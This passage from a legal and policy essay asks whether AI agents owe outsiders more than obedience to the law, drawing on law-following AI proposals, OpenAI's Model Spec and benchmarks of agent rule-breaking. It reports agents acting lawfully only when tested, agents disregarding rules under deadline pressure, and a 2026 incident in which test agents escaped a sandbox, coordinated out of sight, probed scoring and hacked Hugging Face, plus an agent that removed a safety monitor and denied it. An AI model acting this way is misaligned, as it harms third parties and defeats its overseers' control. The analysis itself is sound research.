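A law-following agent refuses an order to break one of the laws it must follow. It also refuses to use illegal means to carry out a lawful order. Case D requires this second kind of refusal, since the firm asked only why deliveries were late. In both situations the agent has to work out what the law is. If it relies on its own reading, it may reach an eccentric conclusion and act on it. It could instead predict what a court would decide, but it should not conclude that an act is lawful because it could hide the evidence, bribe the judge or talk a president into a pardon. Some rules that bind governments hardly ever come before a court, so prediction offers little help with them.

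O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways to enforce the law. Courts could impose penalties after the event, or refuse to enforce contracts that a lawless agent induced someone to sign. For the most sensitive uses, the law could require proof that an agent is law-following before anyone deploys it.

### Whether the proposal can be made to work

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds the legal half of the proposal feasible and the technical half doubtful.

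Spain already recognises *entidades sin personalidad jurídica*, entities without legal personality, which include investment funds and communities of flat owners. They have their own tax numbers, can hold separate assets, and can be sued or fined in their own names. British authorised unit trusts, a type of investment fund, work similarly. Hernandez Delgado suggests that an AI agent could have a comparable status. A regulator would approve it in advance, fines would come out of money set aside for its computing costs, and its licence would be suspended if it kept trying to break the law.

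These examples show that a legal system can collect a debt from something that isn't a person. They offer less support for the idea that the thing itself acts. An investment fund's managers, not the fund itself, read the prospectus and decide to comply. O'Keefe and colleagues' argument requires the AI agent's acts to count as its own, and funds give no precedent for that.

Hernandez Delgado points out that the proposal leaves open whether agents should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent trained on the letter may exploit loopholes, while one that follows the spirit must work out what each law is for. Hernandez Delgado argues that this requires moral and social judgement, so aligning an agent to the law still requires aligning it to values.

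O'Keefe and colleagues partly answer this in their workshop report by stressing that the law has established procedures for resolving disputes about its meaning. An agent can look for the purpose of a clean-air rule in the statute, its history and earlier judgments, which is a narrower task than deciding from scratch how much clean air matters. But these sources sometimes don't settle the question, and the agent then needs the same kind of judgement that the proposal was meant to take away from developers.

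Hernandez Delgado's most substantial objection is that O'Keefe and colleagues call alignment to law especially "tractable" without giving a technical reason to expect it to be easier than any other kind. This seems right, since a law's democratic backing is a reason to train an agent to follow it but doesn't make the training more likely to succeed. Hernandez Delgado also warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent behaves lawfully while someone is testing it and breaks the law once oversight weakens, citing experiments in which AI models recognised that they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour. This is a serious problem for any scheme that certifies agents before release, so Hernandez Delgado recommends monitoring them afterwards as well. It would be an equally serious problem for a duty that went beyond the law, so it gives no reason to prefer the compliance view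 to its rivals.

### The settings behind "obey the law"

Even if developers can make an agent follow whatever law they specify, they still have to specify it. Kolt and colleagues list five decisions this involves. The last column of the table below adds an example of what each decision can change.

| Decision | Some of the options | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Where the agent operates or its servers are; where the developer, deployer or user is | Whether a phone call may be recorded without telling the other party |
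| Areas of law | Private law, such as tort and property; public law, such as criminal and constitutional law | Whether an agent may commit a tort that is not a crime |
| Method of interpretation | By the wording, as textualists prefer; by the purpose, as purposivists prefer | Whether the divided factory in case C still needs a filter |
| Level of assurance | A probability of compliance; a formal guarantee | How many violations a developer accepts in advance |
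| Enforcement | Technical measures; legal sanctions | Whether a forbidden act is blocked or punished later |

Whether an agent's action is lawful can depend entirely on which jurisdiction's law applies. Suppose a buyer in New York asks an agent to negotiate by phone with a seller in California. The agent records the call to keep an accurate record of the terms, but doesn't tell the seller. New York generally allows any participant in a call to record it, while California generally requires the consent of everyone on a confidential call. If the developer has told the agent to follow the law of the place where its user is, the recording is lawful. Kolt and colleagues also mention the location of the people an agent affects, and under that rule the same recording is illegal.

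Both settings are reasonable. The first is easy to apply, since an agent usually knows where its user is but may not know where a stranger is. The second gives the seller the protection that Californians expect at home. The choice matters a great deal for the compliance view, because the agent has done everything it owes the seller under the first setting but has violated the only duty it had under the second.

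Courts have rules for deciding which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute, and an agent could try to apply them. But those rules are complicated, and two courts may disagree. To be safe, an agent could instead follow the strictest law that might apply. This would work well for phone calls but badly for political speech, because the strictest law may forbid criticising a government.

Kolt and colleagues also ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should have the authority to choose. Giving it to users is awkward for the compliance view, because a principal who can choose the jurisdiction will tend to choose a lenient one, and a limit that principals can change protects third parties poorly.

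The level of assurance is how reliably an agent follows a rule once the rule's meaning is settled, which is separate from uncertainty about what the law requires. An agent that complies 99.9 percent of the time but takes 10,000 legally significant actions a day will break the law about ten times a day. A formal guarantee, which is a mathematical proof that the system can't violate a given specification, would remove those failures if someone could write the specification.

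An agent also needs a separate limit on how much legal risk it may take. Suppose the agent in New York estimates a 30 percent chance that a court would apply California's rule. It records the call if its developer has told it to avoid acts that are more likely than not to be illegal, but asks for the seller's consent first if the limit is a 10 percent risk. O'Keefe and colleagues don't say what the limit should be, though they doubt that an agent should avoid every act that might be unlawful. People don't hold themselves to that standard, and some laws change only because somebody tests them.

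### Guilty minds

Most crimes require both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind, called mens rea. The Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal statutes, recognises four such states: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Often the state of mind determines whether an act is a crime. A traveller who takes someone else's suitcase by mistake, for example, has not committed theft.

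It is hard to say what would count as a mental state in software. A fact may appear once in billions of pages of a model's training text, and the model may be unable to produce it when asked. There is no legal test for whether the model "knows" that fact. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that many mental states in law are plausibly functional. On this account, an intention is largely a plan or disposition to bring something about, and a system could have one without any inner experience. Courts can't observe human intentions directly either, so they infer them from circumstances.

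They suggest several kinds of evidence. A court might presume that an agent knows whatever was in the material it was given for the task. It could also consider the principal's instructions, how the developer trained the system, and the step-by-step reasoning that many models write out before acting. If the agent in case D had written that the password clearly belonged to somebody else but would probably still work, most people would readily say that it knew. The absence of such a sentence would prove much less, because researchers do not know how faithfully written reasoning reflects the process that produced the action.

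Another approach is to drop the mental element and ask only whether the agent did the forbidden thing. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a crime of deceptive business practice, which a person commits by knowingly or recklessly making a false or misleading written statement to obtain property. The simplified rule would forbid an agent from ever making such a statement, whatever it believed. This protects buyers well, but an agent would break the rule by repeating in good faith a manufacturer's false claim that a coat is waterproof. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore also consider a softer test, which an agent fails if a reasonable person with its information and abilities would have expected the harm. An agent that had read a laboratory report on the coat's leaking seams would fail, but one that had seen only the manufacturer's brochure might pass.

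The softer test is sensible, but it differs from the law that applies to people. It holds an agent liable for what a reasonable person would have expected, whereas a human defendant is liable only if they knew the truth or consciously disregarded the risk. An agent with the abilities of an expert would also have to notice more than most salespeople do. So a legislature that adopted this test would be making a new decision about how much care agents owe to outsiders, not just extending existing duties to software.

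### Whether sanctions deter software

Legal duties usually come with sanctions. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) calls AI agents de facto subjects of law because their conduct either complies with the law or violates it, whatever their formal status. He lists ways to punish them, including confiscating their assets, barring them from certain activities, modifying them and destroying them.

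Kolt sees difficulties with all of these. Developers and users may not want to build in sanctions that could cost them business. If agents come to exceed human abilities, people may be unable to switch them off. And threatening an agent may have no effect, because its motivations may be quite unlike a person's or a company's. A fine deters people because they want the money for something else, and prison deters them because their lives are limited, but an agent may have nothing comparable to lose.

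Some of these measures can work without deterring anyone. Switching off an agent that breaks into computers stops it from breaking into more, and fining the principal may lead the principal to buy a better agent. But both come after at least one violation, and fines work only if the victim can trace the act to someone who can pay.

Kolt instead prefers an agent that takes Hart's internal point of view, and so obeys legal rules even when nobody will enforce them. He admits that such an agent is difficult to build and perhaps harder to verify, since AI systems tend to find shortcuts that satisfy a measurement without achieving what it was meant to measure. Reliable behaviour would be enough for most third parties, but the agent's attitude matters when nobody is observing it or when a rule's wording leaves room for evasion.

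### Tests of agents at work

Researchers have begun to test whether agents obey the law when breaking it would help them finish a task. The results below come from models released up to early 2026 and may not hold for later ones.

In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) asked six agents to scrape (automatically collect content from) the landing pages of 1,895 popular websites. Of these sites, 1,626 prohibited scraping in their terms of service or in robots.txt, a file that specifies which parts of a site automated visitors may access. They counted an agent as compliant if it fetched no ordinary content from a site that prohibited scraping.

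When told only to scrape, five of the six agents almost never complied with the site's rules, and the sixth, Grok 4.2, complied 11 percent of the time. Telling the agents to respect the rules raised Claude Opus 4.6's compliance to about 40 percent. Pasting the rules into the prompt brought Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro above 70 percent, while Qwen3 Max stayed at 2.9 percent. When told to ignore the rules, Claude refused 99.7 percent of the prohibited requests. It also refused 98.5 percent of the requests for sites that did not prohibit scraping, so it was apparently reacting to the prompt's wording rather than the sites' rules.

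These figures are not a general rate of lawbreaking, because terms of service are contracts, and people dispute whether they bind a visitor who never clicked to accept them. An agent that followed only the core of criminal law might reasonably ignore many of them. On 1,024 of the sites, the written terms prohibited scraping but robots.txt did not, so an agent that checked only that file, which is designed for machines, would have found no prohibition. Imperial and colleagues also tested 180 people, who complied about as rarely as the agents and turned down permitted requests far more often. People's behavior can therefore differ greatly from what the law would require of them, and an agent that imitated ordinary users would not meet the as-if-human standard.

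*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested whether AI agents would infringe copyright even when they could do the job lawfully. It asked 11 models to choose images for websites, merchandise and pitch decks from a collection of 100 copyrighted photographs and 100 similar ones in the public domain. A suitable lawful image was always available, and the agents could check whether an image was copyrighted by reading the file's copyright notice. When the request was neutral, agents still chose copyrighted images about as often as people did. When both were told to respect intellectual property, agents were substantially more likely than people to choose an infringing image.

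*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested whether agents disregard a rule they have been shown, which is different from failing to look one up. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant, with instructions to care about cost and delivery times. A buyer needed toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, but an environmental regulation in the prompt required a certified supplier, and the cheapest of those charged $5,200 and took five days longer.

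When the prompt stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied in every trial. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Complying also cost $2,400, so a company that treats the fine as a price would break the rule and pay only if an auditor noticed. Compliance fell from 100 to 34 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100 to 48 percent for Gemma 4, but did not change for five models. When the fine was large and likely, Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100 percent compliance.

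Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a well-known study of day-care centres, in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they took it as the price of being late. In the toner test, some agents weighed the penalty on their principal's behalf, as the bad man would on his own, and for those agents a weak penalty was worse than none. The fine would fall on the company, not the agent, so the result does not show that software fears punishment.

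The headline result, that compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 percent across the models, is harder to interpret because it averages over three wordings of the rule. Under one wording, certification was "not mandatory", so an agent that chose the cheap supplier had arguably broken no rule.

Time pressure had a more worrying effect. In some trials, the prompt stated the regulation as a fact rather than a command and mentioned a small and unlikely fine. When the buyer in these trials pleaded an urgent deadline, compliance fell to 9 percent or less in every model, though some were already low; Grok 4.1 Fast complied only 8 percent of the time without the deadline. Adding an instruction to follow all applicable laws, whatever the user asked, restored full compliance only in Qwen 3.5 Flash. No other model exceeded 45 percent.

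The violations were at least easy to see, because in 96 percent of 6,743 cases the agent mentioned the regulation in its stated reasoning and still recommended an uncertified supplier.

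## Whether the case for stopping at the law is stronger or weaker for AI

The purchasing agents in the toner trials often fell short of the law. If developers fix that, so that an agent obeys the law as reliably as a careful person would, then on the compliance view it owes third parties nothing more. For firms, this conclusion rested on three premises about managers: they spend other people's resources, they have no public mandate, and they don't know enough to set social policy. Each premise has to be reexamined when software does the manager's job.

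### Other people's money

Friedman allowed an executive to be generous in private life, with his own salary and time. An AI agent has neither, so anything it gives away belongs to somebody else. Its scruples also come from a developer that is not a party to the deal. Suppose a developer trains a purchasing agent not to bargain with small family businesses, and this costs the average customer $20 a year. With ten million customers, the developer has redirected $200 million a year of their money to a cause it likes.

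The objection is much weaker if the developer announces the policy. A customer who knows that the agent won't haggle with corner shops, and uses it anyway, has accepted the limit, much as a buyer of timber shares may accept that managers will spare a forest. An agent also has no career or comforts to protect, though its developer has commercial interests that could affect its behaviour. OpenAI (2025), the company behind ChatGPT, addressed that risk in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. The October 2025 version forbids them to pursue revenue for the company. The first premise is therefore a reason to disclose an agent's limits, but it doesn't settle what those limits should be.

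### Private legislation

The premise about mandates gains far more strength when the agent is an AI. If a lawyer who dislikes evictions refuses the work, the landlord will find another lawyer. But if nearly every landlord in a country drafted notices with the same model, and its developer had trained it to refuse to draft eviction notices from November to March, the developer would come close to imposing a winter ban on evictions. France has such a ban, but its elected legislators passed it and can repeal it.

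OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a similar worry as one reason for the company's approach. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. Instead, they should follow a "chain of command", in which OpenAI's rules take priority over instructions from businesses that build products on the model, which in turn take priority over the user's. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

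One advantage of law here is its public authority. Kolt and colleagues point out that members of the public can write to legislators, comment on draft regulations and serve on juries, and that officials often have to give reasons for their decisions. People who will never agree on whether an act is right can often accept a procedure for deciding whether it is lawful. A more intelligent model would not remove the disagreement because intelligence alone, as OpenAI observes, does not determine how to trade one value against another.

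The other advantage is that people can find out in advance what the law requires. A landlord can look up the notice period for an eviction before buying a flat, but not how a future model will respond to a tenant's hardship.

A developer can partly match the second advantage by publishing its rules, but it can't easily match the first. OpenAI says that dozens of employees have contributed text, staff from across the company approve the final changes, and the public can send comments. However, nobody outside the company can vote the result down. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record four revisions between September 2025 and August 2026, and another followed in October.

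Competition between developers makes their rules less like legislation. If one model refuses to draft the eviction notice, the landlord can try another whose developer has different rules. The argument also depends on who made the law. Kolt and colleagues claim legitimacy for laws in democracies governed by the rule of law, so an agent working under a dictatorship has much less reason to treat the law as the public's considered judgement.

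A developer that requires nothing of its agents beyond obeying the law is also making a choice for many people. If the agents take every lawful gain, firms that never thought about the matter will start taking gains they used to leave alone, and the people who lose out did not vote for that either. A defender of the compliance view can reply that the public has at least authorised the law as a baseline. That is a good reply to a developer with unusual moral opinions, but legislators chose the baseline with human beings in mind.

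### What an agent can know

An agent may know more law and chemistry than any plant manager and still know very little about the situation it is acting in. OpenAI notes that a model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and rarely knows the user's full circumstances or what safeguards exist elsewhere. An agent asked to draft redundancy notices for 200 workers may be unable to tell whether the owner is stripping a healthy company of its assets or saving the other 800 jobs, whereas a human manager can usually find out.

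Outsiders could also exploit an agent's sympathy. If a negotiating agent gives way whenever a seller pleads hardship, every seller has a reason to plead hardship, and the agent can't check in person whether the claim is true. To defend against this kind of manipulation, OpenAI told its models in the October 2025 Model Spec not to reinterpret higher-level rules because of a moral appeal in a lower-level message, such as a warning that thousands of people will die unless the model complies.

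So the third premise gains force against agents that make sweeping social judgements, but it has less force where an agent knows exactly what it is doing. The agent in case C, which split a factory into two companies to avoid a filter rule, wrote the papers itself and had every reason to expect the emissions to stay the same. An agent that can't tell whether the redundancies are justified has no better grounds for assuming they are harmless, and it can at least ask about them.

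### Law and side effects in the Model Spec

OpenAI's rules for its models require more than obeying the law. The October 2025 version required models to operate within "applicable legal constraints", and neither users nor businesses building on the model could override that rule. OpenAI gave the locations of the business and the user as examples of what might determine which law applies, but did not mention the location of anyone else affected.

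Some rules in the same version went further than the law does in many places. Models had to refuse requests for private information about people, even if it was available online, and requests for messages designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group, which political campaigns routinely and legally produce. Users could not switch these rules off. Hacking and deception required explicit authorisation from someone entitled to give it. This requirement should have stopped the agent in case D, because its principal never mentioned breaking into a supplier's computers.

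These prohibitions are compatible with OpenAI's argument about adjudicating morality, which concerns models that would decide which instructions to obey by asking what is good for society. A model can refuse to give out home addresses without making that judgement, and users can read the rule beforehand.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. The revised document's five organising values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Care includes attending to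 the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms, which are close to Friedman's "ethical custom".

Most of these rules protect outsiders only conditionally. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Legal compliance is one of the firm limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged from the previous version. The description of the top level, called "root", now puts more emphasis on not breaking applicable law or exposing private information, and less on preventing physical harm.

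OpenAI has lowered the rank of its rule on side effects. It added the rule in September 2025, when it began writing rules for agents that act in the world. Under the October 2025 text, models had to keep their actions proportionate to the task, prefer steps they could reverse, and minimise disruption to users "as well as non-users". It was then a root rule, which no user could override. Mowshowitz reports that it is now a user-level principle, which users can explicitly override. He regrets the change, but relays an assessment by the AI model Opus that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. The older text did already let a user and a model agree on which side effects were acceptable.

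Even as a root rule, the rule about side effects would have done little for the outsiders in cases B and C. OpenAI's examples were mostly accidents and overreach, such as deleted files, emails the user did not want sent, and unplanned purchases. In case B, high petrol prices are how the pricing agent achieves its goal, so a rule about side effects hardly applies to them. And if a user can override the rule, the model does not really owe strangers that protection, just as I would not really owe my neighbour $50 if a passer-by could cancel the debt.

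OpenAI's position is therefore mixed. Its firm prohibitions contradict the claim that an AI agent owes third parties only obedience to the law, but many of its defaults let the principal decide how third parties are treated, much as the compliance view would. The position also describes what OpenAI wants, and the company acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

### Restraints that legislators took for granted

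Elhauge argues that legislators keep the law lenient because conscience and social pressure also restrain people. If that is right, a legal minimum that works well enough for people may be too low for AI agents that lack those restraints.

A human consultant's conscience might make them uneasy about writing a business plan for a tobacco company, and they might say so or turn the job down. OpenAI uses this request as an example and wants the model to write the plan. It counts a response that begins with ethical questions about starting a tobacco company as a violation. There is a case for this, since tobacco is legal and many users would resent a lecture, but it removes a hesitation that some human advisers would have. Training can make a model refuse things, and in that sense a model can have something like a conscience. But the developer chooses what it refuses, and every copy has much the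 same disposition. The October 2025 Model Spec compared the model to a "conscientious employee" who may politely push back but respects the user's final decision.

Large projects have usually needed many people, any of whom might refuse to take part. Suppose the scheme in case C requires a lawyer, an accountant, a plant manager and two engineers. If each independently has a one in ten chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. Five copies of the same model, given the same information, are likely to respond alike, so the chance of a refusal might stay close to 10 percent. This similarity can also protect outsiders, because if the developer has trained the model to refuse such schemes, all five copies will probably refuse, and the manufacturer can't get round them by finding a more willing accountant.

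A human colleague who goes along with a scheme may still tell a regulator or a journalist about it. In October 2025 OpenAI forbade its models to act as enforcers of law or morality, and gave whistleblowing as an example. The rule is understandable, because a model that reports people on a mistaken suspicion could do serious damage. OpenAI monitors for misuse itself. After human review, it may refer cases to the police if they involve an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety, but lawful pollution would not normally qualify.

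Reputation also restrains people and AI agents differently. A manager whose plant makes the neighbours ill may meet them at the school gate. An agent has no such encounters, and its principal can replace it with a new copy that has no history. Its developer does have a reputation, and OpenAI listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its goals. This could be a stronger restraint than a plant manager's embarrassment, since the developer may lose customers everywhere after a scandal involving one agent. But it works only for harms that people notice and trace to a model. The family living near the factory in case C would probably blame the manufacturer, if they learned what had happened at all.

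Fear of prosecution can reduce legal harm too, because people who fear it tend to keep some distance from the legal limit, especially when they are unsure where it is. Suppose 50 plants operate under case C's threshold of 100 tonnes a year, and cautious managers keep each plant's emissions at 80 tonnes, for a total of 4,000. Agents that measure precisely and don't fear prosecution might run every plant at 99 tonnes. The total would rise to 4,950 tonnes, almost a quarter more, without any plant breaking the rule. If regulators chose 100 tonnes because of how managers usually behaved, emissions would now be higher than they intended. They could lower the threshold to 80, but plants that still had cautious human managers would then have to cut their emissions as well.

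Agents also lack some human motives for doing harm, such as a grudge against a neighbour or a bonus for closing a deal. But in cases B and C the harm comes from pursuing profit, and the principal supplies that motive.

### Whether people still supply the restraint

The natural reply is that all of these restraints still apply to the people around the agent. Traffic law relies on the driver's conscience, since the lorry has none. The people who train, deploy and instruct an agent all have reputations and colleagues, and any of them can go to prison.

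This reply is convincing when a principal orders the harmful act. A landlord who tells an agent to evict a dying tenant knows what will happen and can feel ashamed of it. The reply is much weaker when the agent chooses the means. The manufacturer in case C just asked for lower compliance costs, and may see only a line in a report about the plant no longer needing a filter. The developer knows a lot about the model but nothing about the plant. Each can reasonably believe that somebody else is responsible for what happens to the neighbours, so guilt does little to restrain them.

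Contracts can also change who has reason to fear liability. Kolt and colleagues mention developers that promise to defend customers against certain third-party claims over their AI systems' unlawful activities. Such a promise gives the developer more reason to build a careful agent but gives the customer less reason to supervise it.

People can stop an agent from causing harm only if they learn about it in time, which often depends on what the agent tells them. Constantin reports that in October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Even an honest agent may make far more decisions than its principal has time to read about.

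If the agent in case C warned the manufacturer that the neighbours would breathe the same fumes as before, conscience and fear of the local newspaper could restrain the manufacturer as usual. A defender of the compliance view might say that the agent owes this warning to its principal, who would want to know. But a principal who would rather not know could tell the agent to leave such warnings out. If the agent should still give the warning for the neighbours' sake, it owes them something that the law may not require.

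### Law as a lower bound

Kolt and colleagues rest much of their case on the legitimacy of law, and they complain that companies write the rules for today's models with too little public input or scrutiny. They nonetheless treat law as a "lower bound" rather than the only standard for agents. They want it to complement other approaches, such as drawing ethical guidelines from public deliberation and collecting judgements from demographically diverse groups.

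Their legitimacy argument does not support stopping at the law, because it shows only that a developer has little authority to impose disputed moral opinions on its customers. The compliance view also requires that every duty beyond the law be disputed, or that only a developer could define such duties, and neither is plausible. Hardly anyone thinks it acceptable to cheat a confused pensioner with a series of statements that are each literally true, so a developer that trains its agents not to do this is not taking sides in a moral controversy. For duties that people do dispute, public deliberation could supply some of the authority that a company lacks, although its conclusions would not have the standing of a statute.

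As with firms, deference to legislators favours stopping at the law mainly where they have examined a practice and chosen to permit it. Many legislatures have taxed tobacco and restricted its advertising but kept it legal, so a developer whose models refused to help any tobacco company would be overruling a public decision. But the legislators behind a clean-air rule may never have considered whether a factory could avoid it by splitting into two companies on paper. If they hadn't, an agent that refused to file the paperwork for the split would not be overruling any decision of theirs.

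## When the law arrives after the harm

Legislators often have no view on a practice because it is newer than their rules. In *Where the Law Ends* (1975), a book about how societies control corporations, the law professor Christopher Stone treated this as a lasting weakness of law, which mostly reacts to problems. A drug company's chemists may suspect that a product is dangerous years before any legislator has heard of it, and patients keep taking it in the meantime. Stone thought it dangerous to let managers believe that they have no responsibilities until a law gives them some.

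Stone added that lawmakers write rules without good information, much of which only the companies have, and that the rules are then hard to apply. *Stone* (Hirschtick, 1976), a review of the book, explains why enforcement is difficult. A fine falls on the company, and so on its scattered shareholders, while the managers who made the decision usually keep their jobs. Prosecutors can pursue the managers instead, but they have to establish who was responsible, and in large companies bad news tends not to reach the top. Even if a manager loses in court, insurance or the employer may pay. Stone wrote that "the people who call the shots don't bear the risks," as quoted in a Cato Institute article.

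He also expected legislators to favour penalties that take back a company's unlawful gains over penalties it would fear. A company that must return its gains only when a court learns of the violation still comes out ahead on average.

Stone wanted the law to act earlier, by regulating how companies make decisions. A statute could require a company to put a named person in charge of evaluating its laboratory data, and punish that person for neglecting the task. It could also require companies to study the likely effects of major decisions before making them. But he rejected the idea that better laws would make corporate responsibility unnecessary.

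### Missing rules, limited reach and slow enforcement

Law lag is the time between when a harmful practice appears and when a legal rule effectively restrains it. In the simplest case, no rule exists. For example, an agent might reserve every early slot at a driving-test centre in case its customers want one, then cancel the unused slots the night before, leaving learners to wait months for a test. If no rule forbids this, a person could lawfully do the same, but could not do it at forty centres at once, as an agent could.

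In other cases, a rule binds people but does not cover acts by an AI agent, as with the stray password in case D. Or a rule clearly applies, but regulators and courts enforce it so slowly that most of the harm happens first.

The as-if-human standard closes only one gap, which is that some laws cover people but not software. It treats the agent as if it were a person, so a law against break-ins covers break-ins by software. It doesn't help when the law would let a person do the same thing, such as take all the driving-test slots. It also doesn't make courts faster. A developer could avoid the need for a court by building an agent that reliably follows the standard, but enforcement matters when an agent fails to.

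Law does not always lag behind technology. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, notes that not every new technology leads to litigation. If a thief tells an agent to empty somebody's bank account, courts can convict the thief under laws much older than computers. Cases in which nobody gave such an order are harder.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Several such cases came to light in 2026, when AI agents under test broke into other organisations' computers. The best documented is the July attack on Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate them from the internet. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI on 4 August that it had failed to confirm that the sandbox was secure, and that an agent had escaped by exploiting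 a software vulnerability. According to OpenAI, its AI then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers (Boone, 2026).

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated at OpenAI's request. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face believed that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, but METR concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring it. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days, and the agents accessed five customer datasets.

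Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that OpenAI also restricted the investigators' access and kept the final say over publication. METR's findings are therefore better evidence of how the agents cooperated than of how often OpenAI's agents behave this way.

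Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. OpenAI has since conceded that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response" (quoted in ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*). In May, OpenAI agents had already taken over a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems to share test answers. Anthropic also disclosed four incidents in which its model Claude hacked into outside systems during exercises, and Google and Meta admitted that their models had misbehaved too.

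These agents did things that could send a person to prison, so the attack is poor evidence about harm that the law permits. But it does test Friedman's assumption that the law keeps harm to outsiders within acceptable bounds.

### A hacking law that requires intent

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes Justice Department guidance that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. A person who types in a stolen password knows those facts. It seems that nobody at OpenAI knew them at the time; the state attorneys general cited a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that the company took a week to notice. The agents may have known in some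 functional sense, but prosecutors can't charge them. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the statute as it stands.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, saw the facts differently. He told a Senate hearing that if someone replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout the reports on the incident, they would read like a criminal indictment that included a confession. Ohm was in effect applying the as-if-human standard. His substitution is persuasive about how serious the conduct was, but it also adds 700 guilty people who didn't exist. Prosecutors could have charged each of those employees, and perhaps the company as well, but because software did the hacking, they have to find intent in someone who apparently didn't know that an attack was under way.

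Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, argued to Johnson that a company can plead ignorance only the first time. After a second or third intrusion, it knows what its agents can do. This is a good argument that the company was careless, but it is less clear that it shows a crime. Suppose one test run in 1,000 leads to a break-in. A developer that plans 10,000 runs can be almost certain of at least one break-in without knowing which run will cause it or whose computers it will affect. A firm building a large dam may be equally sure that a worker will die in an accident, yet nobody calls the firm a murderer. A court might still accept Kajunju's argument, but courts tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

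Congress could change the law. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports on a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. According to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026), a developer would be liable for failing to implement reasonable safeguards if it knew, or had reason to know, what its system could do. Prosecutors would then have to prove that people were careless, which is much easier than proving that anyone intended the break-in. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) adds that state attorneys general could bring cases as well as the federal government.

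The bill's test for operators is less promising. It would apply to someone who knowingly runs an agent that "recklessly" causes hacking damage. If the recklessness has to be the agent's, courts would again have to decide what counts as a state of mind in software. The bill also faces political opposition. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and the White House. Even if the bill passed, it could not apply to July's attack, because the American constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

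### Incidents that nobody had to report

The hacking statute has a gap in its reach, but no rule required the attack on Hugging Face to be reported. California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws for AI developers, but according to *Media Monitor*, these laws require reports only of "critical safety incidents". These are incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or that involve deception that materially increases catastrophic risk. The attack injured nobody, as far as anyone knows, and cost far less than $1 billion.

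The case for deception is more arguable, because hundreds of agents had coordinated out of their developer's sight. California's SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. Lawyers could argue about whether July's events met all these conditions. *Media Monitor* reports MIT Technology Review's view that OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose the incidents. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, but did not disclose the May intrusions until outside researchers had uncovered them.

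That silence may have mattered, because Hugging Face might have tightened its security if it had known in June that agents under test were getting out and taking over other people's websites. But if a developer owes outsiders only obedience to the law, OpenAI probably owed them no warning. The as-if-human standard doesn't help, because the law doesn't generally require a burglar to report his own burglary.

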